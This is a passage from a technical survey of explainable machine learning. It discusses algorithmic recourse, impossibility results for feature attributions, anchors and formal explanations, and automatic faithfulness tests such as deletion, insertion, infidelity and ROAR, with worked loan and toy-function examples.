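Advice that changes only causes of the outcome avoids this problem under either of two conditions. The first is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and on its effects are drawn afresh before the next application, as the weather is. The second is that these influences stay the same and the old and new files give the same information about them, as they do in many simple models, including linear ones with additive noise.

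In experiments on college admissions, the researchers retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice. Their acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80% if the advice came from counterfactuals or causal recourse, but did not drop if the advice was improvement-focused. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiments show how badly advice can fail when gaming is easy, but not how often it is easy in practice.

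Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens over many rounds of advice and retraining. They call a model stable if retraining it on people who have responded to it returns the same model. For linear scores and quadratic costs of effort, they prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

κ < γ / (βΛ)

Here κ measures how easily people can change their features, γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β is an upper bound on how fast the loss's slope can change. Λ is larger when features have strong effects on one another or on the outcome, and when some changes take little effort. Retraining therefore converges if people respond weakly enough to the model. On credit data, models that took causal effects into account gave people less reason to game them. The setting is simplified, since the best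 action is the same for every applicant.

Some decisions involve a fixed number of places, so applicants compete with one another. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two places per round. Four people apply, the top two get in, and the other two learn that they need a score of 0.51. Both reach it and reapply alongside two newcomers, one of whom has a higher score. One place goes to the newcomer, so one of the two who followed the advice fails again.

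Their method advises people to aim for a score above the last threshold where necessary. One part of the system learns how to reach a given target score with little effort, and the other learns which target to set by trial and error in a simulation where people may give up, fail to make a change or wait before reapplying. The second part's reward depends on reliability, the share of people who get in after following the advice fully, and feasibility, the share of refused people who manage to follow it and reapply. Very demanding advice would be reliable, but hardly anyone could follow it.

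In simulations, this balanced the two rates better than earlier methods did. However, the number of places stays the same, so if more people follow the advice than there are places, some must fail.

### When similar people get opposite advice

Even with a fixed model and no competition, two people with almost identical files may need opposite advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) gives the example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. The score is x², where x is the average brightness of the background minus that of the person. If the background is slightly lighter than the person, the easiest fix is to lighten it further, and if it is slightly darker, the easiest fix is to darken it, even though the two pictures can look the same.

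An attribution provides recourse if changing the features in the direction it indicates achieves the person's target within the distance they can manage. If the target is farther away than that, the definition allows any attribution. An attribution is continuous if it never jumps when the input changes slightly. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any such distance and almost any kind of target, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and be continuous.

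The function f(x) = x² shows the conflict. Suppose a person wants to raise the score by at least 1 and can change x by at most 1.

1. Moving left by 1 changes the score by (x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x, which is at least 1 only if x ≤ 0.
2. Moving right by 1 changes it by 1 + 2x, which is at least 1 only if x ≥ 0. Shorter moves never succeed where the full move fails.
3. The attribution must therefore be negative for every x below 0 and positive for every x above 0.
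4. If it is continuous, it must equal 0 at x = 0.
5. But a person at 0 can reach the target by moving to −1 or to 1, so the attribution there has to point left or right. It can't be 0, which is a contradiction.

SmoothGrad gives the attribution 2x for this function, which is continuous but equals zero at x = 0 and so gives no advice there. Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it is within reach, so their advice has to change abruptly at some point. For example, if a bank approved everyone outside a circle, the closest approved point would flip to the opposite side of the circle as an applicant moved through the centre.

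Such jumps usually happen at only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, but anyone close to one has near neighbours who get very different advice. Fokkema and colleagues would still give up continuity rather than recourse. This seems right, since an applicant gains nothing from advice that matches her neighbour's but doesn't work.

One solution is to list every option that works instead of picking one. Suppose the person with the score x² needs to raise it by only 0.5. Moving left then works for every x up to 0.25, and moving right works for every x from −0.25 upwards, so people between those points get both options. As x increases, the list gains one option before it loses the other, so people with nearby values of x always share at least one option. A single attribution would still have to jump from left to right somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25.

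Another option is to restrict the model. If the score is continuous and the approved region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved files is also approved, each applicant has exactly one closest approved file. This counterfactual changes continuously with the applicant's own file. The loan formula satisfies these conditions, but most neural networks and tree ensembles don't.

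It can also help to explain the decision in terms of different features. The profile picture's score is its contrast, so the website can tell everyone to increase it. This advice never changes abruptly between similar pictures, but each person still has to work out whether to make the background lighter or darker.

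## What may be concluded from an explanation

An explanation describes the model at one input, sometimes together with a baseline or a counterfactual, and people use it to predict what the model will do elsewhere. Advice based on an explanation, for example, works only if the model behaves as expected on an input it hasn't scored yet. Two especially common inferences are that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the output, and that a feature with zero attribution doesn't matter.

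Published medical studies have used both positive and near-zero Shapley values to draw conclusions about a feature's effect. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* interprets a positive Shapley value to mean that the feature "generally increases the output of the model". In a study of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative risk of death. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote this study in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

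### Why both inferences fail

The refused applicant's table is a counterexample to the first inference. Her savings have an attribution of −15 because she has less than the average applicant, even though every extra euro would raise her score. In a linear model, you can find the effect of each extra unit of a feature by dividing its attribution by its difference from the baseline, which here gives −15/(1 − 6) = 3 points per €1,000.

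The correction also fails in a nonlinear model. On the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x, and let g rise from 0 with slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.75, then fall with slope −2 to 1 at x = 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so at x = 1 completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But if x drops from 1 to 0.9, f falls to 0.9 and g rises to 1.2.

The second inference fails in the same way. Suppose a function rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 at x = 1. At x = 1, x has an attribution of 0, yet lowering x to 0.9 raises the output to 0.2. Conversely, for the function min(2x, 1), x has an attribution of 1 at x = 1, although the output is the same for every x from 0.5 upwards.

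### No guarantee of beating a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no cleverer way of reading the attribution would solve the problem in general. They treat the question as a hypothesis test. Someone wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows within a distance δ of the input, such as rising or falling as a feature increases. The test sees only the attribution and returns the probability of answering "falling". Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising models, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability over all the falling ones. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "falling" with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem is that every test satisfies

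specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so none is guaranteed to beat guessing. It has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete.
- In an additive model, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues call this linearity, and it follows from the linearity and dummy axioms.
- Some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question.
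- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

Interventional SHAP meets the two conditions on the method, and so does integrated gradients wherever it is complete.

The proof generalizes the example of f and g. Suppose the input is x = 1, the baseline is 0 and δ is 0.1. Near the input, one model equals x and the other equals 2 − x, so both output 1 at the input. From x = 0.9 down to 0, each model continues as a straight line to the same value c, so both attributions are 1 − c. Since c can be any number, every possible attribution is shared by a model that rises near the input and one that falls there. If a test answers "falling" with probability p for that attribution, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p. If the baseline is a dataset, each line's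 slope can be chosen so that the model's average output over the dataset is c.

This works at any input, whereas the theorem that attributions can't both provide recourse and be continuous only implies that they fail at some input. Knowing the score doesn't help either, because both models have the same score.

Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that the plain gradient passes such a test if the neighbourhood is small enough. This is true of any single differentiable model, but the size required depends on the model. For any fixed neighbourhood, some models are flat at the input and change sharply just beside it, so their gradient is misleading.

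When the class of models is restricted, an attribution can determine a model's slope even if the attribution's sign is a poor guide to the slope's sign. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2 and a baseline on which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The attribution is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. The two signs disagree for 31% of the models, so predicting the slope's sign from the attribution's sign is no better than always predicting a negative slope. But someone who knows that the model has this form can calculate a from the attribution, and the slope is exactly 8 times the attribution plus 7.

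### Experiments on eight datasets

A theorem about all possible networks might not describe trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were sets of small images. For each of 20 test cases, they raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tried to infer from the attribution alone whether the output was higher on average when the feature was raised than when it was lowered, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

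SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

Part of this failure comes from the rule they tested for the first question, which was to answer "higher" if the attribution exceeded some threshold. That rule would also fail on the bank's formula, where below-average savings get a negative attribution. With the average as the baseline, the sign of the attribution depends on which side of the average a person is on, as well as on the direction of the slope. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline removes this problem in a linear model. In the experiments, integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline than with the average, but was still often close to guessing, so the rule can't account for all of the failure.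 The image results matter less in practice, since they concern single pixels and people usually want to know about larger regions.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from an attribution. To find out whether €4,000 more in savings would get the applicant a loan, the bank can add that amount to her recorded savings and score her file again, which takes one evaluation.

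It takes more to show that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the features. They query n random points in a range of length δ and conclude that the feature matters if the output changes at any of them. If it has no effect, this is always correct. If it changes the output by at least ε somewhere, they give the probability of noticing as

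1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries have a 92% chance of at least one success. If ten features can change together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22,000 queries.

These figures seem too optimistic. If the output changes only at the edge of the range, half of the surrounding interval lies outside it, so the chance per query is 20% for one feature and 0.2¹⁰ for ten. Reaching 90% would take about 22 million queries for ten features. A grid avoids the problem. If you divide each feature's range into thirds and query the middle of every cell, no point is more than 0.0084 from a query, so you can't miss a change of 0.01. That takes 3 queries for one feature and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that exponential growth is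 unavoidable here if all you know about the model is L.

L is hard to bound tightly for a neural network. Tree ensembles have no L because their outputs jump, but their split thresholds are known. If an ensemble splits savings at 20 thresholds, 21 queries are enough to find exactly how the applicant's score depends on her savings when the rest of her file stays the same.

### Anchors

An applicant usually can't query the bank's model, so she depends on what the explanation implies about other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a method that makes this explicit by giving an anchor, a rule that the explained case satisfies and that nearly always leads to the same prediction. An anchor for the refused applicant might be "savings of at most €2,000 and debts of at least €5,000". Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share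 of all cases that satisfy it. In an example from *A Sea of Words* (2022), four words in a restaurant review formed an anchor for a positive prediction, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

The original proposal, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough. In the later formulation, which *MAnchors* (2025) sets out, the algorithm maximizes coverage among the rules for which

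P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where τ is the required precision and δ the accepted risk of error. The standard software for text goes back to preferring short rules because, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains, they tend to cover more cases.

To estimate a rule's precision, the software generates samples that keep the words in the rule and change the others, then counts how often the prediction stays the same. For a single rule chosen in advance, 59 unchanged predictions in a row would give 95% confidence that the precision is at least 95%. Comparing many rules takes more samples, so the software uses an algorithm that concentrates them on the most promising rules. The precision also depends on how the samples are generated, and the official version for text generates them differently from the original paper. Anyone who reports an anchor should therefore say how its samples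 were generated.

### Ruling out possible models

Günther and colleagues ask a more general question than Bilodeau and colleagues, namely whether the explanation reveals anything at all about the model's other predictions. Let F be the class of models the recipient considers possible. The prediction f(x₀) lets her discard every model in F with a different output at x₀, and the explanation lets her also discard those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of n other cases, it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on the sample that was still possible after she saw f(x₀).

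An explanation can rule out some models without telling the recipient anything about the model's predictions in other cases. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero at x₀ rules out only trees that split exactly there. Moving such a split very slightly gives a tree that is not ruled out and makes the same predictions on the whole sample. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is also uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful.

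The results depend on F, and for counterfactuals also on whether the explanation gives the closest input with a different decision or just any such input:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded slope; all polynomials | Functions with bounded slope and curvature; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
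| Interventional SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, any flip | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the counterfactual's score is reported |
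| Counterfactual, closest flip | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The function x − 0.001 sin(2000x) shows the difficulty with gradients. It never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope at 0 is −1. A bound on the slope doesn't help, because the slope can still change abruptly next to the input. But if the slope is s at the input and changes by at most β per unit, raising the feature by t raises the output by at least st − βt²/2. Suppose the slope for savings is 3 points per €1,000 and changes by at most 0.5 for each further €1,000. Any increase below €12,000 is certain to raise the applicant's score. However, the guaranteed gain never exceeds 9 points, so she still can't conclude that any amount of saving would earn her the 12 points she needs. Günther and colleagues suggest reporting a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within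 it, which makes the gradient informative even if the recipient otherwise knows only that the model's slope is bounded.

Interventional SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the explained case. If all features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such a case. A deep enough tree can therefore produce any predictions on the sample and keep the same SHAP values by using one more leaf to restore the average. This makes SHAP uninformative even for additive models built from deep trees, although it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and a suitable sample uses them all, leaving none to restore the average. The negative result assumes continuous features, so it doesn't directly cover loan files full of yes-or-no answers, where many applicants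 share values.

A counterfactual that is only required to flip the decision establishes the model's decision at that one point and nowhere else. If the model's score is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, a counterfactual that clears the threshold by s points also guarantees approval for every application within a distance of s/L. In the example with the score 2 × income + savings − 10, L is √5. An income of €40,000 with savings of €25,000 scores 0.5, so the applicant could miss that target by about €2,200 in straight-line distance and still get the loan.

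The closest flip is informative without any such assumption, because every file nearer to the applicant's must get the same decision as hers. Her closest approved file was €8,900 away, so she can conclude that an extra €5,000 in both income and savings, a distance of about €7,100, would not have been enough. This reasoning fails if the search changed only one feature at a time, since random cases almost never differ from hers in a single feature.

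Exact solvers can prove that a counterfactual for a tree ensemble is the closest one, so Günther and colleagues go too far when they write that practical counterfactuals never come with this guarantee. Even a solver that stops early gives a lower bound on the distance, which shows that there is no counterfactual within that smaller radius.

The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, as long as any anchors among them don't overlap. Averaging SHAP values over thousands of applicants therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself.

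### Worst cases and trained models

An explanation counts as informative only if it rules out some pattern of predictions with certainty, which evidence rarely does. An "uninformative" explanation can therefore still support conclusions about other applicants. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 97%. For any sample, some deep tree has this precision and still treats every case in the sample as an exception, so the anchor counts as uninformative. But the bank's model existed before the sample was drawn. If new applicants come from the distribution used to measure the precision, each one who satisfies the rule has a 97% chance of the same decision. The model's average output, which is a fact about other applicants, can also be calculated from the SHAP values and the score. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work.

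A related objection is that training may never produce the models in the proofs. These models can be simple, since Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem needs piecewise linear functions with only a few pieces, but a network's ability to represent a function is no evidence that training will find it. Gradients and LIME work on some tabular datasets, which suggests that some trained networks are simple enough for local methods. You can't tell from the attribution whether your network is one of them, but you can check by running it on altered inputs.

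Explanations can also suggest hypotheses without proving them. For example, LIME highlighted words from message headers, which gave Ribeiro and colleagues a reason to test their classifier on web pages. The theorems don't count against this use, because Ribeiro and colleagues based their conclusion on the follow-up test. Günther and colleagues likewise accept explanations as heuristics for debugging and exploring data.

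This defence is weaker when the hypothesis is about the world rather than the model. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds all performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Even when the maps agree, a highlighted wave could mean that its height, its shape or its timing matters. *Explainable AI needs formalization* states that most popular methods give importance to variables with no statistical association with the outcome, as in the example of breakfast and diabetes. Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are correlated, no total ranking of them can be both stable and faithful.

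### Proving that some features are enough

Formal explanations use proof instead of sampling. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. Vidal and Ferry describe anchors as heuristic approximations of such sets.

The usual algorithm starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Suppose the bank offers its three-feature loan only to people who earn up to €40,000. The refused applicant has €1,000 in savings and €6,000 in debt.

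1. Free her income. Her best possible score is 20 + 40 + 3 − 12 = 51, which is below 55, so income can stay free.
2. Free her savings as well. With enough savings she would pass, so savings must stay fixed.
3. Free her debt instead. Without debt she could score 20 + 40 + 3 = 63, so debt must stay fixed too.

Her savings and debts together guarantee the refusal, so no permitted income would have got her the loan. The attribution of −2 for her income doesn't prove this. But the proof covers only people with exactly €1,000 in savings and €6,000 in debts. For continuous features, a rule with ranges, such as "savings of at most €1,000 and debts of at least €6,000", is more useful. If a solver proves that such a rule has no exceptions, the rule is an anchor with 100% precision.

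This procedure needs one check per feature, but for a neural network each check can take exponential time. It finds a set from which nothing can be removed, but a different set might be smaller. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) places the search for the smallest set in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class above NP, for general networks, and proves the same even for networks that add up terms with only a few features each. It also reports that current verification software doesn't scale to state-of-the-art networks.

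Simpler architectures reduce the computation needed. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so the largest effect of one feature doesn't depend on the others. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to find the smallest sufficient set with a number of checks that grows only logarithmically, each on one of the small networks. For larger networks, *FAME* (2026) finds sets that are provably sufficient but may include more features than necessary, and it provides a way to measure the worst-case excess. It produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small photographs.

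### Which assumption supports which conclusion

| What you have | What you also need to know | What you may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP values or complete integrated gradients | Nothing more | How far the output is from the baseline output, and how the method divides that difference |
| The same | The model is linear | Which way, and how fast, the output changes with each feature, once you divide by the distance from the baseline |
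| SHAP values | The model is a tree of limited depth | Some patterns of predictions are impossible, though the theorem doesn't identify them |
| A gradient | A limit on how fast the slope changes | Which way the output moves, up to a distance you can calculate |
| A counterfactual that is any flip | Nothing more | That exact file gets the other decision |
| The same, with its score | A limit on how fast the output changes | Files close to the counterfactual get the other decision too |
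| A counterfactual that is the closest flip | A proof that it is the closest | Every file nearer to the original gets the original decision |
| An anchor with 97% precision | New cases come from the distribution used to measure it | About 97% of the new cases that satisfy the rule get the same prediction, but not which ones |
| A formal explanation | The range of values the proof covers | Every case in that range with the listed values gets the same prediction |
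| Direct queries | A limit on how fast the output changes, or the thresholds of a tree model | Whether the feature affects the output anywhere in the range you queried |
| Any of these | A causal model, with evidence for it | Whether changing the feature would change the real outcome |

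## Testing explanations by computation

An explanation is useful as evidence about a model only if it describes the model accurately, a property called faithfulness. Researchers have devised many automatic tests of faithfulness, most of which change the input, run the model again and check whether the output changed as the attribution suggested. These tests need few resources and no human judges, but different tests often rank different explanations best.

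### Why there is usually no answer key

You can check a classifier's predictions against the labels in a dataset, but no dataset records how much each feature contributed to a model's output. Even when we know the whole model, as we do with the bank's formula, the contribution of the refused applicant's savings still depends on the baseline. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so a feature's importance is defined only as whatever the algorithm computes.

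Unlike most properties of an explanation, estimation error can be checked against a correct answer. Once you have chosen a value function, you can compare the estimates from KernelSHAP and competing methods with the exact Shapley values. This comparison shows how accurate the estimates are, but not whether Shapley values were the right thing to estimate.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test replaces an input's features with baseline values one at a time, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and runs the model after each step. The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. With d features, the scores are

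Deletion = Σᵢ f(x with its top i features replaced)

Insertion = Σᵢ f(baseline with the top i features of x restored)

where i runs from 1 to d. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score count as faithful.

The model f = a + 3b outputs 2.5 at a = 1 and b = 0.5. Suppose a averages 0 and b averages 0.5.

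| Baseline | Feature ranked first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | b | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 |
| Zeros | a | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Averages | b | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 |
| Averages | a | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 |

Replacing b with zero lowers the output by 1.5, and replacing a with zero lowers it by 1, so the ranking with b first scores better on both tests. Replacing each feature with its average instead changes the output only for a, because b is already at its average. The ranking with a first then scores better on both tests.

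In a linear model, the best order always comes from ranking features by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the test's baseline. Integrated gradients and single-baseline Shapley values equal these products if they use the same baseline as the test, so methods that share the test's baseline have an advantage. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that with a baseline of zeros, gradient times input and integrated gradients both get the best possible deletion score on a linear model.

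### How far rankings move on real networks

Picard and colleagues ran both tests on more than 20,000 explanations of two image networks, with up to 11 baselines, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. Deletion's ranking of the attribution methods depended so heavily on the baseline that, they warn, someone could choose a baseline to favour a particular method. Insertion's rankings were steadier on one network, a ResNet-50, but less steady on the other, a vision transformer. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to fix this, but the rankings still depended on the baseline.

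The steadier insertion rankings aren't necessarily more accurate. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline, which is unlike any training image. The researchers measured how unusual each image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary ones. Insertion may therefore favour methods that quickly make the image resemble the training images, whether or not they identify what the network relied on.

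A good baseline should remove information without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. None of the usual baselines did both well, and the ones that removed more information produced stranger images. For some baselines, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image containing nothing else. Filling the gaps with a generative model can put back the information the test removed. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a correct explanation ranks the snow first. But when the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the classifier's score hardly falls and the explanation appears wrong.

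To fix this, they compute a separate baseline for each network. They search for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, so that the output consists only of that layer's constant terms. To keep the image from becoming too strange, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average. This baseline balanced the two requirements better than the others did, but the experiments did not check whether tests using it rank attribution methods correctly. Even if the whole image carries no information for the network, patches of it could still affect the network when the test pastes them into a photograph.

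A test can share a procedure, as well as a baseline, with a method it evaluates. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). Feature ablation replaces each feature with its average and records the change in output. One of their tests, the faithfulness estimate, also replaces features and checks how well the attributions match the resulting changes. On cases that every model classified correctly, feature ablation's average score ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across groups of models, on a scale from −1 to 1. KernelSHAP's ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 and LIME's from −0.08 to 0.28.

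Pereira and colleagues suspect that the scores are near-perfect because the test and the method work in almost the same way. A deletion test on the same cases barely separated the three methods, whose averages differed by at most about 0.04 within a group. KernelSHAP used only 200 samples per explanation, on datasets with 93 features on average, so sampling error may explain part of its low score.

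### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests the numbers. You draw a random perturbation I, subtract it from the input, and compare the change in output with the change that the attribution φ predicts:

Infidelity = E[ (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Here φ · I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Lower is better.

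The infidelity formula treats attributions as slopes. For f = a + 3b at the input (1, 0.5), suppose the perturbation sets either a or b to zero, with equal probability, so that I is (1, 0) or (0, 0.5). The gradient (1, 3) correctly predicts drops of 1 and 1.5, so its infidelity is 0. Gradient times input gives (1, 1.5) and predicts drops of 1 and 0.75, so its infidelity is 0.75²/2, or about 0.28. Yet (1, 1.5) correctly gives each feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. A fair test of such contributions must first divide each one by the feature's distance from the baseline.

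The choice of perturbations also determines which attribution scores best. Sarpong and Commey report Yeh and colleagues' result that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares fit of the output changes to the input changes. LIME without bins solves a similar regression, so it has an advantage whenever the test draws its perturbations the way LIME draws its samples. Small random noise tests something close to the gradient, while removing whole features tests their contributions over a larger change in the input.

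### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations only select a set R of features, such as the words that mattered most in a review. Two common measures for these are

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

where s is the score for the predicted class. A low sufficiency value is good, because it means that the selected features support the prediction almost as well as the whole input does. A high comprehensiveness value is good, because it means that the prediction suffers without them.

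Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case in which a different attribution does best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model has four features, each 0 or 1, and its score is 20 when all four are 1. Setting only feature 1 to 0 lowers the score by 12, and the corresponding drops for features 2, 3 and 4 are 3, 2 and 1. If only two features stay at 1, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Infidelity is computed here with perturbations that remove one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's top two features.

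| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For any two measures, the table contains two attributions that they rank in opposite orders. For example, the first attribution scores better than the second on infidelity but worse on sufficiency. Every number is exact, so more computation wouldn't remove the disagreement, which comes from interactions between features. Removing feature 1 does the most damage when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing by themselves.

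### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Applied to the tests described so far, plus one called faithfulness correlation, the scheme looks like this:

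| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts as favourable | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The attribution predicts the change in score | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of n features replaced | The score drops more when the replaced features have larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The score falls | One comparison |
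| Deletion | Top 1, 2, 3, … features removed | The score falls | Sum or average |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Only the top 1, 2, 3, … features kept | The score is high | Sum or average |

They argue that "faithful" means only that a claim about the model is accurate, and that an attribution doesn't determine which claim people should read into it. If a bank names savings and debt as the reasons for a refusal, it could mean that it would have approved the applicant without those two problems, or that they were enough for it to refuse any application. Comprehensiveness tests something like the first claim, and sufficiency something like the second. They think the choice between the two claims depends only on the purpose of the explanation.

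This is more convincing than searching for the one true measure, since once the numbers in their example are known, there is nothing left for such a measure to reveal. It also prevents developers from choosing the measure on which their own method does best, because they have to state the purpose before they see any scores. But a purpose may not settle every choice. When Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to letters explaining refused credit, the purpose favours a baseline close to the approval threshold but doesn't settle how to treat interactions.

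### Removing features and retraining

Tests that remove features can confuse the loss of information with the strangeness of the altered input. A network's score may fall because a grey square hides the dog's face, or because the network has never seen a grey square. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test in 2019 that avoids this by training a new model on the altered data. Sarpong and Commey describe the procedure, called remove and retrain (ROAR):

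1. Use the attribution method to rank the features of every case in the dataset.
2. Mask the top k% in each case.
3. Train a new model on the masked data and measure its accuracy on masked test cases.
4. Repeat with k% of the features masked at random.

If an attribution method finds important features, masking them should reduce accuracy much more than masking random features. A companion test keeps only the top k% of features and checks whether a new model can still learn from them.

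Retraining makes the masked inputs familiar, but the new model may not work like the one being explained. In the loan data where a permanent contract always coincides with a steady income, the bank's model ignores the contract. If you mask income and retrain, the new model uses the contract instead and is just as accurate. The test would rate income as unimportant, although the bank's model depends on it. The masks can also leak information. If an attribution method highlights differently shaped regions for cats and dogs, the new model can learn to tell the animals apart by the shapes of the masks.

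This makes ROAR better suited to identifying which features carry information about the outcome than to checking an explanation of a deployed model. It also requires a lot of computation, because each method and each value of k needs at least one full training run.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues' first sanity check needs no retraining and replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, which should change the attributions. You can randomize a single layer, or start at the output and work down until the whole network is random. The second check trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its attributions with those of a network trained on the real labels. Guided backpropagation modifies the backward pass so that only positive signals get through. It failed the first check because its maps still showed the outlines of the object in the image after much of the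 network had been randomized.

Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would explain nothing, yet it would pass because randomizing the network would completely change its attributions.

Failing a sanity check is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found in 2021 that the result can depend on the task. Alexander Binder and colleagues added two objections in 2023. First, when you randomize only the upper layers, the lower ones still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and strong signals tend to affect the output even through random weights. An accurate attribution should therefore keep some resemblance to the original. Second, a check that favours low similarity favours noisy maps, since two noisy maps rarely look alike. The checks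 are still useful for screening out methods that hardly depend on the model, but they are a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

### Building data with a known answer

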